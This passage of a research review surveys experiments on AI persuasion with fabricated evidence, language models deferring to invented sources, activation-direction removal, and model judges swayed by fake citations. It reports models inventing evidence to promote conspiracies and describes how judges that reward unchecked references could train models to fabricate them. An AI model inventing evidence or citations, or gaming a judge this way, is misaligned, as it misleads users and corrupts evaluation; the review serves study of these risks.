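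*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) came closer to isolating the cue by comparing four ways of displaying citations in an AI search tool with a version that displayed none. Only a sidebar, which kept the sources visible beside the text, increased agreement with claims about the topic. Credibility ratings changed little. One positive result among four displays could be due to chance. If the result replicates, visible sources can affect belief with little effect on credibility ratings.

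### Steering people to right and wrong answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025; an earlier version listed Philipp Schoenegger first) used quiz questions, which have correct answers, unlike opinions on policy. Quiz takers chose between two answers to each of ten questions while chatting with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them successfully.

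| Persuader | Correct when it argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy by about 12 points when truthful and lowered it by about 15 when deceptive. Deception had the larger effect in points, but accuracy could fall by about 70 points and rise by only about 30. Truthful persuasion removed about 41% of the errors people would otherwise have made, while deceptive persuasion made about 22% of their correct answers wrong. Neither measure shows which kind of persuasion is inherently stronger.

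People's agreement with Claude's wrong answers also fell over the ten questions, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their agreement with its right answers held fairly steady. Agreement with human persuaders showed no such decline. Most persuasion experiments would miss this effect because people use an unfamiliar system only once, a limitation that *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also points out. Similarly, someone who reads about an invented institute in a single article has no chance to learn to distrust the article's author.

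Claude's advantage over people may have come partly from its tone. It used more words of total certainty, such as "completely", and such words predicted agreement. But *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found in an experiment that detailed answers in a moderately confident tone were the most effective. Overconfident answers shifted people's beliefs but were less likely to make them switch sides. A model's confidence also tends to change when it starts inventing evidence, because it can make up a survey with whatever precise results it needs.

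### Conspiracy theories argued both ways

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, made the most thorough comparison of true and false persuasion. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about (belief rated between 25 and 75 out of 100), then discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. In three of the studies, the instructions for both sides explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence. A fact-checking AI with web access classed 91% of the theories as false.

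| Model | Belief when promoting | Belief when debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

On average, promotion and debunking worked about equally well in the first two studies. Removing the safeguards made little difference, because the ordinary GPT-4o promoted conspiracies just as readily. In the first study, however, debunking produced more large shifts, moving 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion. Promotion mostly persuaded people that there might be some truth to the theory.

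There were exceptions. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

People in these two studies also rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger and more informative than the debunking model's, and no more biased. But in the paper's pooled analysis of all four studies, the debunking model received the higher ratings, which is hard to reconcile with the separate results.

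The last three rows of the table come from the fourth study, which used leading models of early 2026. When promoting conspiracies, Gemini made the most false claims and had the smallest effect of the three, while Claude made half as many and had the largest effect. This suggests that false claims were not what persuaded people, but only weakly, because the models differ in many other ways, including how often they followed the instruction.

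When the researchers told a fourth model, GPT-5.2, to promote a conspiracy, only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief fell by 14 points. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused in another 15.6%, so the result does not show that accurate claims fail to promote conspiracies.

### What the truth constraint removed

In the third study, the researchers dropped the permission to invent and told GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". This truth constraint cut the promoting effect by roughly two thirds but left debunking about as effective as before.

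Part of the drop came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model did not promote the theory, often because it began setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. In those conversations, belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. In the rest, promotion still raised belief by about 7.6 points, 64% of its earlier effect. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the model's failure to comply, but based on these figures, weaker persuasion seems to account for slightly more than half of it.

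The fall from about 12 points to 7.6 gives the closest available estimate of what falsehood adds, roughly a third of the total effect, but the estimate is loose. The researchers recruited the two samples separately, and the participants' average age was 59 in one and 48 in the other. The model may also have complied more often when a theory contained some truth. Most importantly, the constraint applied to every kind of falsehood, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of invented authority. The fact-checker scored each claim from 0 to 100 and counted anything below 40 as false, whether it was a fictitious laboratory or a badly wrong date.

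### Correction and sharing

The effect of promotion was easy to reverse, at least straight away. After the conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used fabricated information, and a new copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the specific false claims. In the first study, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The participant whose belief had reached 99% ended at 10%.

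The correction came within minutes from a model that had the full transcript, along with a notice that the earlier conversation had probably misled the participants. People outside an experiment seldom get such a thorough correction. Without one, some persuasion lasts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a political conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

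Promotion also had little effect on what people said they would post. In the fourth study, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the share of people willing to post in favour of the conspiracy by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion increased it by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Among conversations in which the model followed its instructions, debunking had about three times the effect of promotion on posting.

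The researchers' explanation is that people worry about their reputation and are careful about sharing something that could be false. The consent form may have added to that caution by warning all participants that the information in the study might be inaccurate. People may also not post what they say they intend to, although earlier work has found that intention and posting are related.

### Misleading with true statements

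Even with the truth constraint, GPT-4o increased belief in conspiracies by 4.6 points. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute this to *paltering*, misleading someone with true statements. A model can select suggestive facts, leave out the context that explains them, or put two true statements side by side to imply a connection. Fact-checkers who check each statement separately will find nothing false.

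In each of the first three studies, the researchers also looked at the quarter of promoting conversations with the highest average accuracy. Belief still rose, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. In the first two studies, the rise was close to the overall effect of promotion.

Fabrication therefore does not seem necessary for misleading people, but there are two reasons for caution. An average can hide one invented document that caused most of the persuasion. Also, nobody assigned accuracy at random, so the most accurate conversations may have been about theories with more real evidence behind them, in which case some of the added belief was reasonable.

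The truth-constrained study partly resolves the first objection. Each conversation had about 12 checkable claims, and 5.9% of the promoting ones were false, so the average conversation had fewer than one false claim. Most conversations could have had none, and promotion still worked. Fabrication is probably unnecessary for persuasion, but it may well help, since the constrained model was much less effective.

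### An experiment on the invented source alone

None of these experiments changes only the invented source. O'Brien and colleagues came close with their stories about the Valza Virus, but they compared invented science with activists rather than with no source. The missing experiment would use fixed texts, because a chatbot that improvises will change its arguments whenever its instructions change. The claim about social media moderation from Timm's debate could appear in four versions:

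| | Without a figure | With a figure |
|---|---|---|
| No source | Most users think moderation makes discussion healthier. | 62% of users think moderation makes discussion healthier. |
| Invented source | A Digital Safety Institute survey found that most users think so. | A Digital Safety Institute survey found that 62% of users think so. |

The actual texts would word the claim identically in all four versions. Comparing the rows would show what the institute adds, and comparing the columns would show what the precise number adds. The two may also reinforce each other, since "62%" could look odd without a survey as its source. A control group would read about an unrelated topic, and another group would see a genuine finding with its real source.

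The experiment would need many claims and many invented names. A single name could work unusually well because it resembles a real one, as the "New England Journal of Biology and Medicine" probably did at Yale. The experiment would also need about 1,200 people per group to detect a 2-point effect of the source, if belief changes varied as much as they did when the model promoted conspiracies in the first of the four studies.

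The researchers should let some readers search for the institute and record who does. Afterwards, they could tell people that the institute does not exist, without disputing the claim itself, and measure belief a third time. If belief fell to the level of the group that saw no source, the increase had depended on the institute's name, but if it stayed higher, people no longer needed the institute to believe the claim.

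## Testing whether a language model defers to an invented source

*Source deference* is the tendency to adopt an answer because a source supposedly endorses it. To test a language model for it, a researcher asks the model a set of questions, asks each one again with a note saying that some source endorses a wrong answer, and counts how many answers change. This is simpler than testing a person because the model won't remember being asked the first time.

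### The flip rate

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right unaided. When the note is added, 480 of those 800 answers change to the wrong one that the source endorses. The *flip rate* is the share of right answers lost in this way:

flip rate = 480 / 800 = 60%

The questions that the model got wrong without the note, 200 in all, are excluded. If the model gets them wrong again with the note in place, including them would make 68% of all its answers wrong, but that figure would count errors that the source didn't cause.

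Some of the 800 right answers may be lucky guesses. If each question has two options and the model picks at random whenever it lacks the answer, 200 wrong guesses imply about 200 right ones. In the worst case, all 200 lucky answers flip, which leaves 280 flips among the 600 right answers that weren't guesses, or 47%.

A flip can also be reasonable. If a model assigns 80% probability to one of two answers, it should switch when a source it rates as more than 80% reliable supports the other. A low flip rate is therefore a good result only if the model still accepts correct information from sources, since a model that ignored every source would have a flip rate of zero.

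### "According to the verified source"

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) ran this test on eight models using two-option trivia questions. The note read "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by the wrong option. When asked which planet has a moon called Ophelia, Qwen3.5 correctly answered Uranus without the note, but with it answered "Ophelia is a moon of Saturn."

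The last column of the table applies the worst-case correction for guessing, which is not in the paper.

| Model | Right without a source | Flip rate | Flip rate if all lucky guesses flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 90.6% | 87.5% | 86% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 46.8% | 82.9% | no estimate |
| OLMo-2-32B | 81.8% | 82.8% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.1% | 65.4% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.0% | 62.9% | 58% |
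| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.9% | 44.9% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.1% | 44.7% | 40% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 96.9% | 0.6% | 0% |

Seven of the eight models changed their answers on 45% to 88% of the questions they had first answered correctly. Guessing can't explain most of this. Grok answered nearly all the questions correctly unaided, then changed almost nine in ten of those answers. OLMo-3.1's rate means much less, because its unaided answers were no more accurate than a coin toss, and it is reasonable for a model that can't answer a question to defer to a source. Guessing could also explain much of Qwen3.5's rate.

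Gemini is a real exception. Its 0.6% flip rate covers only the answers that Kumar and Chopra's software could read, about 77% of the total. But even if every unreadable answer to the note had been a flip, Gemini's rate would be about 30%, still the lowest of the eight models. Kumar and Chopra don't explain why Gemini differs.

"The verified source" is also an unusually pure appeal to authority. It names no institute, author or journal that the model could recognise or look up, so the word "verified" is the only reason to believe it.

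### Stronger wording and better placement

To test whether any note would have the same effect, Kumar and Chopra changed the wording but kept the question and the wrong answer the same. The weakest version was "One source suggests the answer might be X, not Y." A firmer one was "It is strongly suggested that the answer is X, not Y", and the strongest cited the verified source. All five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) changed their answers least often with the weakest note and most often with the strongest. Gemma-4 got 10% of questions wrong without a note, about 13% with the weakest note, 21% with the firmer one and 67% with the strongest.

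The weakest note also expresses doubt ("might be"), so authority and certainty increase together. The firmer note, which sounds confident but names no source, is a partial check on this. For Gemma-4, it had only a fraction of the effect of the verified source.

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on mathematical, legical and medical reasoning, telling them that a person at one of four levels of expertise in the field had endorsed an answer. The more expert the endorser was said to be, the more often a wrong endorsement misled the models, and the more confident the models became in the wrong answer.

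The models also gave fewer wrong answers when Kumar and Chopra imitated retrieval by moving the endorsement from a note into a block formatted as a retrieved document. The rate of wrong answers fell from 85% to 41% for Qwen3.5, from 98% to 70% for GPT-OSS, from 89% to 57% for OLMo-2 and from 83% to 64% for OLMo-3.1. The headline flip rates therefore probably overstate the effect of one misleading web page, though the rates for documents are still high. Qwen3.5 also followed the note far more often in this experiment than in the main one, where its flip rate was 45%, so its susceptibility depends heavily on details of the set-up.

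### Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user

Developers already train models against *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user says. If source deference is the same habit, that training should reduce it too. Kumar and Chopra compared the verified source with a user who wrote "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is" followed by the same wrong option.

| Model | Extra wrong answers, verified source | Extra wrong answers, expert user |
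|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 points | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

Grok and GPT-5.4 hardly deferred to the user but often deferred to the invented source. A developer who tested them only for sycophancy would conclude that they keep their correct answers. But OLMo-2 deferred about equally to the source and the user, and the difference was fairly small in Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1.

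The comparison is a little unfair to the user, who is only "pretty sure" and speaks after the question, while the note comes before it. Kumar and Chopra therefore ran a version in which the prompt attributed the same quoted sentence to either a verified expert source or the user. The gap between source and user shrank but was still 20 percentage points in Qwen3.5, 34 in OLMo-3.1 and 50 in GPT-OSS. So wording explains part of the original gap, and much of the rest depends on who is speaking.

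The second wording shrank the gap to 58% of its size under the original wording in all three models, and a third wording, which used labelled fields, shrank it to 45%. Each time, the models agreed to within a fraction of a percentage point. Different models rarely agree so closely, so these exact figures need an independent replication, though the general finding doesn't depend on them.

### Removing a direction inside the model

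A language model represents each fragment of text as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which it updates in a series of steps called layers. The list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If endorsements consistently shift the point in one direction, researchers can estimate that direction and then alter the activations along it.

Kumar and Chopra recorded activations for the same questions with no note (N), with a source endorsing the correct answer (C) and with a source endorsing the wrong one (W). They averaged each set to get μN, μC and μW, and computed

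v = (μC − μN) + (μW − μN), rescaled to length 1

Combining the correct and wrong endorsements keeps the direction from simply representing wrong answers. To remove it from an activation h, they subtracted the part of h that lies along v:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

Here h · v measures how far h extends along v, and α sets how much of that to remove, with 1 removing all of it. For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), setting α to 1 gives (0, 4).

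The table shows how often models still followed the wrong source on the trivia questions, before and after the removal.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 42.7% | 5.2% |
| OLMo-2 | 82.8% | 53.3% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 59.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma-4 | 58.7% | 55.8% |

The effect is large for Qwen3.5, moderate for three other models and close to zero for Gemma-4. In Gemma-4, the direction seems to encode the presence of an endorsement without controlling whether the model follows it.

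Some of the answers counted as recovered still contained the source's error. After the removal, OLMo-3.1 wrote that Barack Obama was born in 1959, the year the source had endorsed, and then added a tag giving the correct year, 1961. The scoring software read the tag and counted the answer as correct. Kumar and Chopra disclose this but don't say how many answers it affects. They found no loss of accuracy on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, but those tests were small enough to miss a drop of 6 to 14 points. They also didn't check whether the altered models could still learn from a correct source, so the method isn't ready to use as a safeguard.

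The researchers also did the reverse, adding the direction when the prompt contained no source. This made OLMo-3.1 switch from right to wrong on 58.8% of questions, GPT-OSS on 32.7%, OLMo-2 on 19.0% and Qwen3.5 on 16.1%. Random directions had almost no effect, which supports their conclusion that the direction is a cause of the behaviour. But the added direction contains no information about which answer to prefer, and with two options, any loss of knowledge shows up as a switch to the wrong one. In a separate test with longer conversations, GPT-OSS fell into repetitive loops in at least one dialogue when the direction was added. Some of the switches could therefore have happened because the added direction damaged the model's performance, not because it made the model defer.

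Kumar and Chopra tested whether models handle sources and users separately. They fitted one direction to wrong sources and another to wrong users, then removed each in turn. The figures are changes in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | Agreement with a wrong source | Agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | user | −10.8 | −41.6 |
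| GPT-OSS | source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | user | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | user | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing either direction mainly affects the behaviour that direction was fitted to. The separation is less clear in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users at least as much as removing the user direction did. In a fourth model, OLMo-2, removing an unrelated direction for the model's assistant persona worked about as well as removing the source direction, so Kumar and Chopra exclude OLMo-2 from their claim.

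The separation is surprising because the source and user directions are nearly the same. In GPT-OSS the angle between them is about six degrees, yet removing the source direction cut agreement with the source by 77.5 points, while removing the user direction cut it by 9.4. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions mostly represent the presence of an endorsement and that the small difference between them represents who made it, but they haven't isolated that difference. The behavioural evidence that source deference and sycophancy are distinct is stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

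### Citations attached to true and false claims

The "verified source" experiments use only a label. AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts by Khurana and colleagues, comes closer to a fabricated reference by giving an author's surname, a journal or other venue, and a year. It pairs both true and false claims with both real and fabricated citations, and includes each claim without a citation for comparison. The claims cover general knowledge, science, law and medicine.

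The earlier tests used only false claims. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) built AuthorityBench's forerunner, FalseCite, from about 82,000 false statements. One prompt read, "Experts at PopCulture.com claim that The Backstreet Boys formed in 1998." Adding a randomly chosen source raised GPT-4o-mini's error rate from 24% to 64%, and adding one that suited the topic raised it to 61%. The error rates of two smaller models, Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B, rose by 15 and 19 percentage points with random sources and by 8 and 11 with suitable ones.

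Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers in FalseCite, and it was right only 75% of the time on a separate set of examples. A scorer that is wrong a quarter of the time would mark about 25% of answers as errors even if a model made none, which is nearly GPT-4o-mini's error rate without citations. Random mistakes like these would hide a difference rather than create one. But Mao and colleagues also note that GPT-4.1 marked answers as wrong when they repeated an obviously implausible source, which could explain why random sources looked more harmful than suitable ones.

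AuthorityBench's results for seven models are below. An error is any answer that the scoring model labelled as a hallucination.

| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, fabricated citation | False claim, no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 39.9% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 21.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 11.2% |
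| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 19.4% |

Khurana and colleagues report that a fabricated citation raised errors on true claims by between 3 and 22 percentage points. For three of the models, the reported increases differ from those in the table by up to about one percentage point, perhaps because the paper mixes results from the full set of prompts with results from a subset of 15,000.

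They also say that every model did worst on true claims with a fabricated citation, but their own figures contradict this. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 42.2% of false claims with no citation and 24.1% of true claims with a fabricated one. DeepSeek's error rates were 19.4% and 16.3%, respectively.

Adding a citation to false claims reduced errors in Llama (by 13.9 points), Claude (by 6.5) and GPT 5.4 mini, as if these models treated the citation as a reason to reject the claim. It raised errors by up to 4.6 points in the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, and barely changed them in DeepSeek. This split is uncertain, because the paper doesn't say whether it measures these changes against each model's overall error rate or its error rate on false claims, and it uses both baselines elsewhere. If Claude's drop is from its overall rate of 24.7%, it made errors on about 18.1% of the cited false claims,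 slightly more than the 17.0% without a citation.

### What counted as an error

It is strange for a fabricated citation to make a model deny a true claim. If models deferred to sources, a citation should make them more likely to accept a true claim, and they should make fewer errors.

One possible explanation is that the models were objecting to the citation. A model might reply that it can't find the paper, or that a medical journal is an unlikely source for a claim about the Backstreet Boys. That would be a good answer, but a scorer told only that the claim is true could mistake it for a denial and mark it wrong. Khurana and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the scorer. It could not look anything up, but its instructions included the correct label for the claim and details of the citation.

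To compare the scoring with human judgement, two researchers labelled 1,500 outputs. The paper reports 90.7% agreement, which, as described, is agreement between the two researchers. It gives no separate figure for how often Qwen3-8B's scoring matched their labels.

Other results fit this explanation. Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by as much as 15.6 points in GPT 5.4 mini, where fabrication itself added only about 4 more. But "real" here means only that the publication exists. In every condition, about half the citations came from a different field than the claim. The researchers had no genuine citations for general knowledge, so they used ones from science, medicine and law. Many of the real citations therefore didn't support the claims they accompanied, and a careful reader would object to them too.

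Error rates were also highest for general knowledge, reaching 35% to 77%, depending on the model, when a true claim had a fabricated citation. They were lowest for legal claims. DeepSeek made errors on 7% of legal claims with a legal citation, but on 36% with a citation from another field.

None of this proves that the models were objecting. Sorting the errors into flat denials and complaints about the source could settle this, but the paper doesn't do so. Without that breakdown, AuthorityBench is good evidence that citations disturb a model's answers, but only weak evidence that they make models defer.

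The format of a citation changed error rates by 4 to 17 points. Putting the source first ("According to...") was one of the two most harmful formats in five models, while giving only a surname and year was the least harmful in six. The region suggested by an author's surname and the prestige of the journal made almost no difference. Across four tiers of prestige, error rates varied by 0.5 to 3.7 points with no consistent trend.

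### When two sources disagree

In the experiments so far, the model's prior knowledge can also affect its answer. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) avoids this by asking about people, places and products that don't exist. Each of 13 open-weight models was given two tables that differed in one detail, such as the date of birth of the fictional Sarah Kim, and had to choose between them. The sources were also invented, and included the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", small-town newspapers, private individuals and social media users.

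A model might prefer one of the tables for unrelated reasons, such as its position on the page, so the researchers first measured its choice with no sources given and subtracted that:

source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

P(A) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer in table A. Suppose it assigns 1986 a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 70% when 1986 comes from the Civil Registry and 1987 comes from a social media user, the preference for the registry is 20 points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this difference over 7,440 pairs of tables, showing the model each pair in both orders.

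All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one labelled as having none. Eleven ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users, and the most common ranking put government agencies first. When the researchers let models say that the question couldn't be answered, 11 of the 13 kept the same ranking. Most models rarely chose that option, although nothing in the tables could settle the disagreement.

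The invented institutions had no reputation, so the models trusted them because their names sounded like a registry or a newspaper. A name like "Digital Safety Institute" relies on the same kind of trust. But the models were only choosing between otherwise equal claims. Trusting a civil registry over an anonymous account on a date of birth is sensible, and the experiment can't show whether an invented registry would make a model abandon something it knew.

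Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor substitute for testing its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, and in 38 of 195 comparisons the models stated a significant preference opposite to the one they showed in their behaviour.

### Repetition beats rank

Repeating the weaker source's table was enough to reverse the ranking. When two social media users gave one date and a government agency gave another, every model preferred the date from social media. That could be a reasonable response to a majority, so the researchers separated the number of sources from the number of copies:

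| What the models saw against one government table | Average shift in preference | Preferred side |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a table, from two different users | 33.9 points | social media |
| Two copies of a table, both from the same user | 30.0 points | social media |
| One table, credited to two users | 6.2 points | government |

The effect came mainly from repeating the text. A second copy from the same person worked almost as well as one from a different person, even though it adds no evidence. Adding a second person without repeating the text had very little effect. Humans show a similar *illusory truth effect*, in which repeated statements seem truer. Sensitivity to repetition is a serious weakness for systems that retrieve documents, since one invented study can appear on many pages.

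Telling the models to weigh credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then retrained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, using the original version as a teacher. The new version lost points for two kinds of departure:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

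D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second, which has four times the weight, makes the student answer as though the repeated table had appeared only once.

This, together with an instruction to consider the sources, reduced the effect of repetition from 45.9 to 9.6 points, a cut of 79.2%, in comparisons between a government source and a table with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. Training had used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the remedy also worked on new types of source. The test covered only one small model and neat tables, where deleting duplicates would also have worked, as the researchers acknowledge. Real web pages tend to repeat a claim in different words, which makes duplicates much harder to find.

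### False advice in a hospital note

The format of a document can give a claim authority even without a named source, and a large medical study suggests that models respond to it. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2026), writing in *The Lancet Digital Health*, gave models three kinds of material containing false medical claims: real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation added, health myths from the discussion site Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios written by doctors. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement from Mount Sinai, the hospital group behind the study, gives the example of a note in which patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus were told to drink cold milk. Several models accepted this as ordinary advice.

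The study tested nine models with more than a million prompts according to its announcement, but 20 models with 3.4 million prompts according to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* and other summaries. Models accepted about 32% of the false material overall, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives acceptance rates of 46.1% for hospital notes and 8.9% for Reddit posts.

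The notes and the posts contained different claims, which could help explain the gap between 46% and 9% that the researchers attribute to clinical language. Popular health myths have been debunked many times, often in text that models were trained on, whereas a single odd recommendation in a long discharge note is new and easy to miss. A fair comparison would put the same false claim into both formats.

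Another part of the study did hold the claim constant. The researchers added ten kinds of bad argument to the false statements, and most made the models less likely to accept them. Saying that many people supported a statement lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points. Only appeals to authority, such as a senior clinician's confirmation, and warnings about the consequences of ignoring the advice raised it. The effect of appeals to authority is better evidence of deference to a source than the comparison between notes and Reddit posts.

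Models again differed widely. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements, while some others, including Gemma-3-4B, accepted more than 60%. A medical model called MediPhi accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. A test of deference therefore has to report refusals as well.

### Why a journal's prestige can be irrelevant

AuthorityBench found that a fabricated citation to a leading journal had no more effect than one to an obscure journal. This seems to conflict with the other experiments, in which government agencies had more influence than social media users, and a verified source had more influence than an unnamed one.

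The results probably differ partly because the experiments varied different things. Every citation in AuthorityBench was a scholarly reference with a name, a venue and a year. A model that responds only to the presence of a reference will respond equally to all of them. Schuster and colleagues varied the type of source, and the difference between a civil registry and a username is obvious from the words alone.

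Wording such as "verified source" or "senior clinician" also makes explicit how much weight to give a claim, whereas a model given a journal's title has to recall the journal's rank and decide that it matters. Schuster and colleagues found that models did prefer some newspapers to others when the prompt stated their circulation. The preference disappeared when they relabelled the same numbers as article IDs, so the models were responding to the stated popularity and not just to a big number.

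The null result could also come from AuthorityBench's design. If many of its errors were objections to a citation that didn't fit the topic, prestige would have had little chance to matter, because *Nature* is as unlikely a source for a boy band's history as a minor journal is. And if a famous name makes a model more likely to accept a claim in some cases and less likely in others, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

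An experiment that nobody seems to have run could distinguish between these explanations. It would use the flip-rate test on a suitable topic, keep the sentence fixed, and change only the source: a leading journal, an obscure journal, an invented journal, or "the verified source". If the flip rate were the same for all three journals, models would be responding to the type of source. If it were higher for the leading journal, AuthorityBench's mismatched citations probably hid the effect of prestige.

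## Testing language models that grade or review text

A *model judge* is a language model that scores, ranks or reviews text. Developers use model judges to compare systems for leaderboards and to grade other models' answers during training, and some scientists use them to review papers. Naboulsi (2026) notes in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that most training and evaluation systems don't check whether a cited work exists, because checking takes a lot of resources.

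A judge's bias towards authority cues could spread through training. A model in training writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. If the judge gives extra credit for a reference without looking it up, an invented reference scores as well as a real one and is easier to produce. The model could then learn to invent references although nobody intended it. Researchers have evidence for separate steps of this process but have not shown the whole of it.

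### Counting changed verdicts

In the basic test, researchers take two answers of equal quality, add an invented reference or an "expert" label to one, and count how often the model's verdict changes. Many models also favour an answer because it appears first or second, so researchers show each pair in both orders.

Suppose a judge picks the first answer 60% of the time when neither has a reference. A researcher then adds an invented reference to answer A in each of 100 pairs:

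| Times the judge picks A | A shown first | A shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Invented reference on A | 75 | 55 | 65 |

The reference raises the cited answer's win rate by 15 percentage points. A researcher who always put the cited answer first would see it win 75 times out of 100 and might attribute all 25 points above an even split to the reference, when 10 of them came from the answer's position.

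Some judges give different verdicts when they see the same comparison twice. Researchers can measure this by repeating the comparison unchanged.

### The first tests

Chen and colleagues (2024) compared human and model judges in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* They changed the answers being judged, in some cases by adding fake references. Both kinds of judge were vulnerable to such changes to varying degrees, and the fake references could disrupt the models' verdicts.

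Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested fake references as one of twelve possible biases. In one of their illustrations, an answer claims that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 and cites page 143 of a book subtitled "The Art Of Decimal-Comparison". For the main test, they had a model insert a fake citation into one answer in each of 150 pairs. They also ran unaltered comparisons twice, which gives a baseline for random changes.

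| Judge | Same verdict on an unaltered repeat | Same verdict after a fake citation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

The fake citation clearly affected ChatGPT, and probably GPT-4o and Qwen2. With 150 pairs, the differences for Claude and GPT-4 Turbo could be due to chance. The measure counts every changed verdict, whether the judge moved towards the fake citation or away from it, so it shows how easily the citation disturbed the judge more than whether the judge preferred it. Invented books and quotations affected the judges more than web addresses, which had the least effect.

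### Labels that judges rarely mention

A label such as "written by a human expert in the field" is easier to test than a reference because adding it doesn't change the text being judged. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached labels of this kind to 100 pairs of explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and 100 pairs of short stories. They swapped the labels within each pair while keeping the texts in the same order. The judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to pick the better text and briefly explain why.

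GPT-4o picked the first explanation in 62% of pairs when it carried the expert label and the second came from "an unknown source", and in 44% when the labels were reversed. This 18-point shift means that GPT-4o chose the expert-labelled explanation in 59% of all comparisons. In the same test, labelling an explanation as the work of a "human author" shifted the result by only 7 points.

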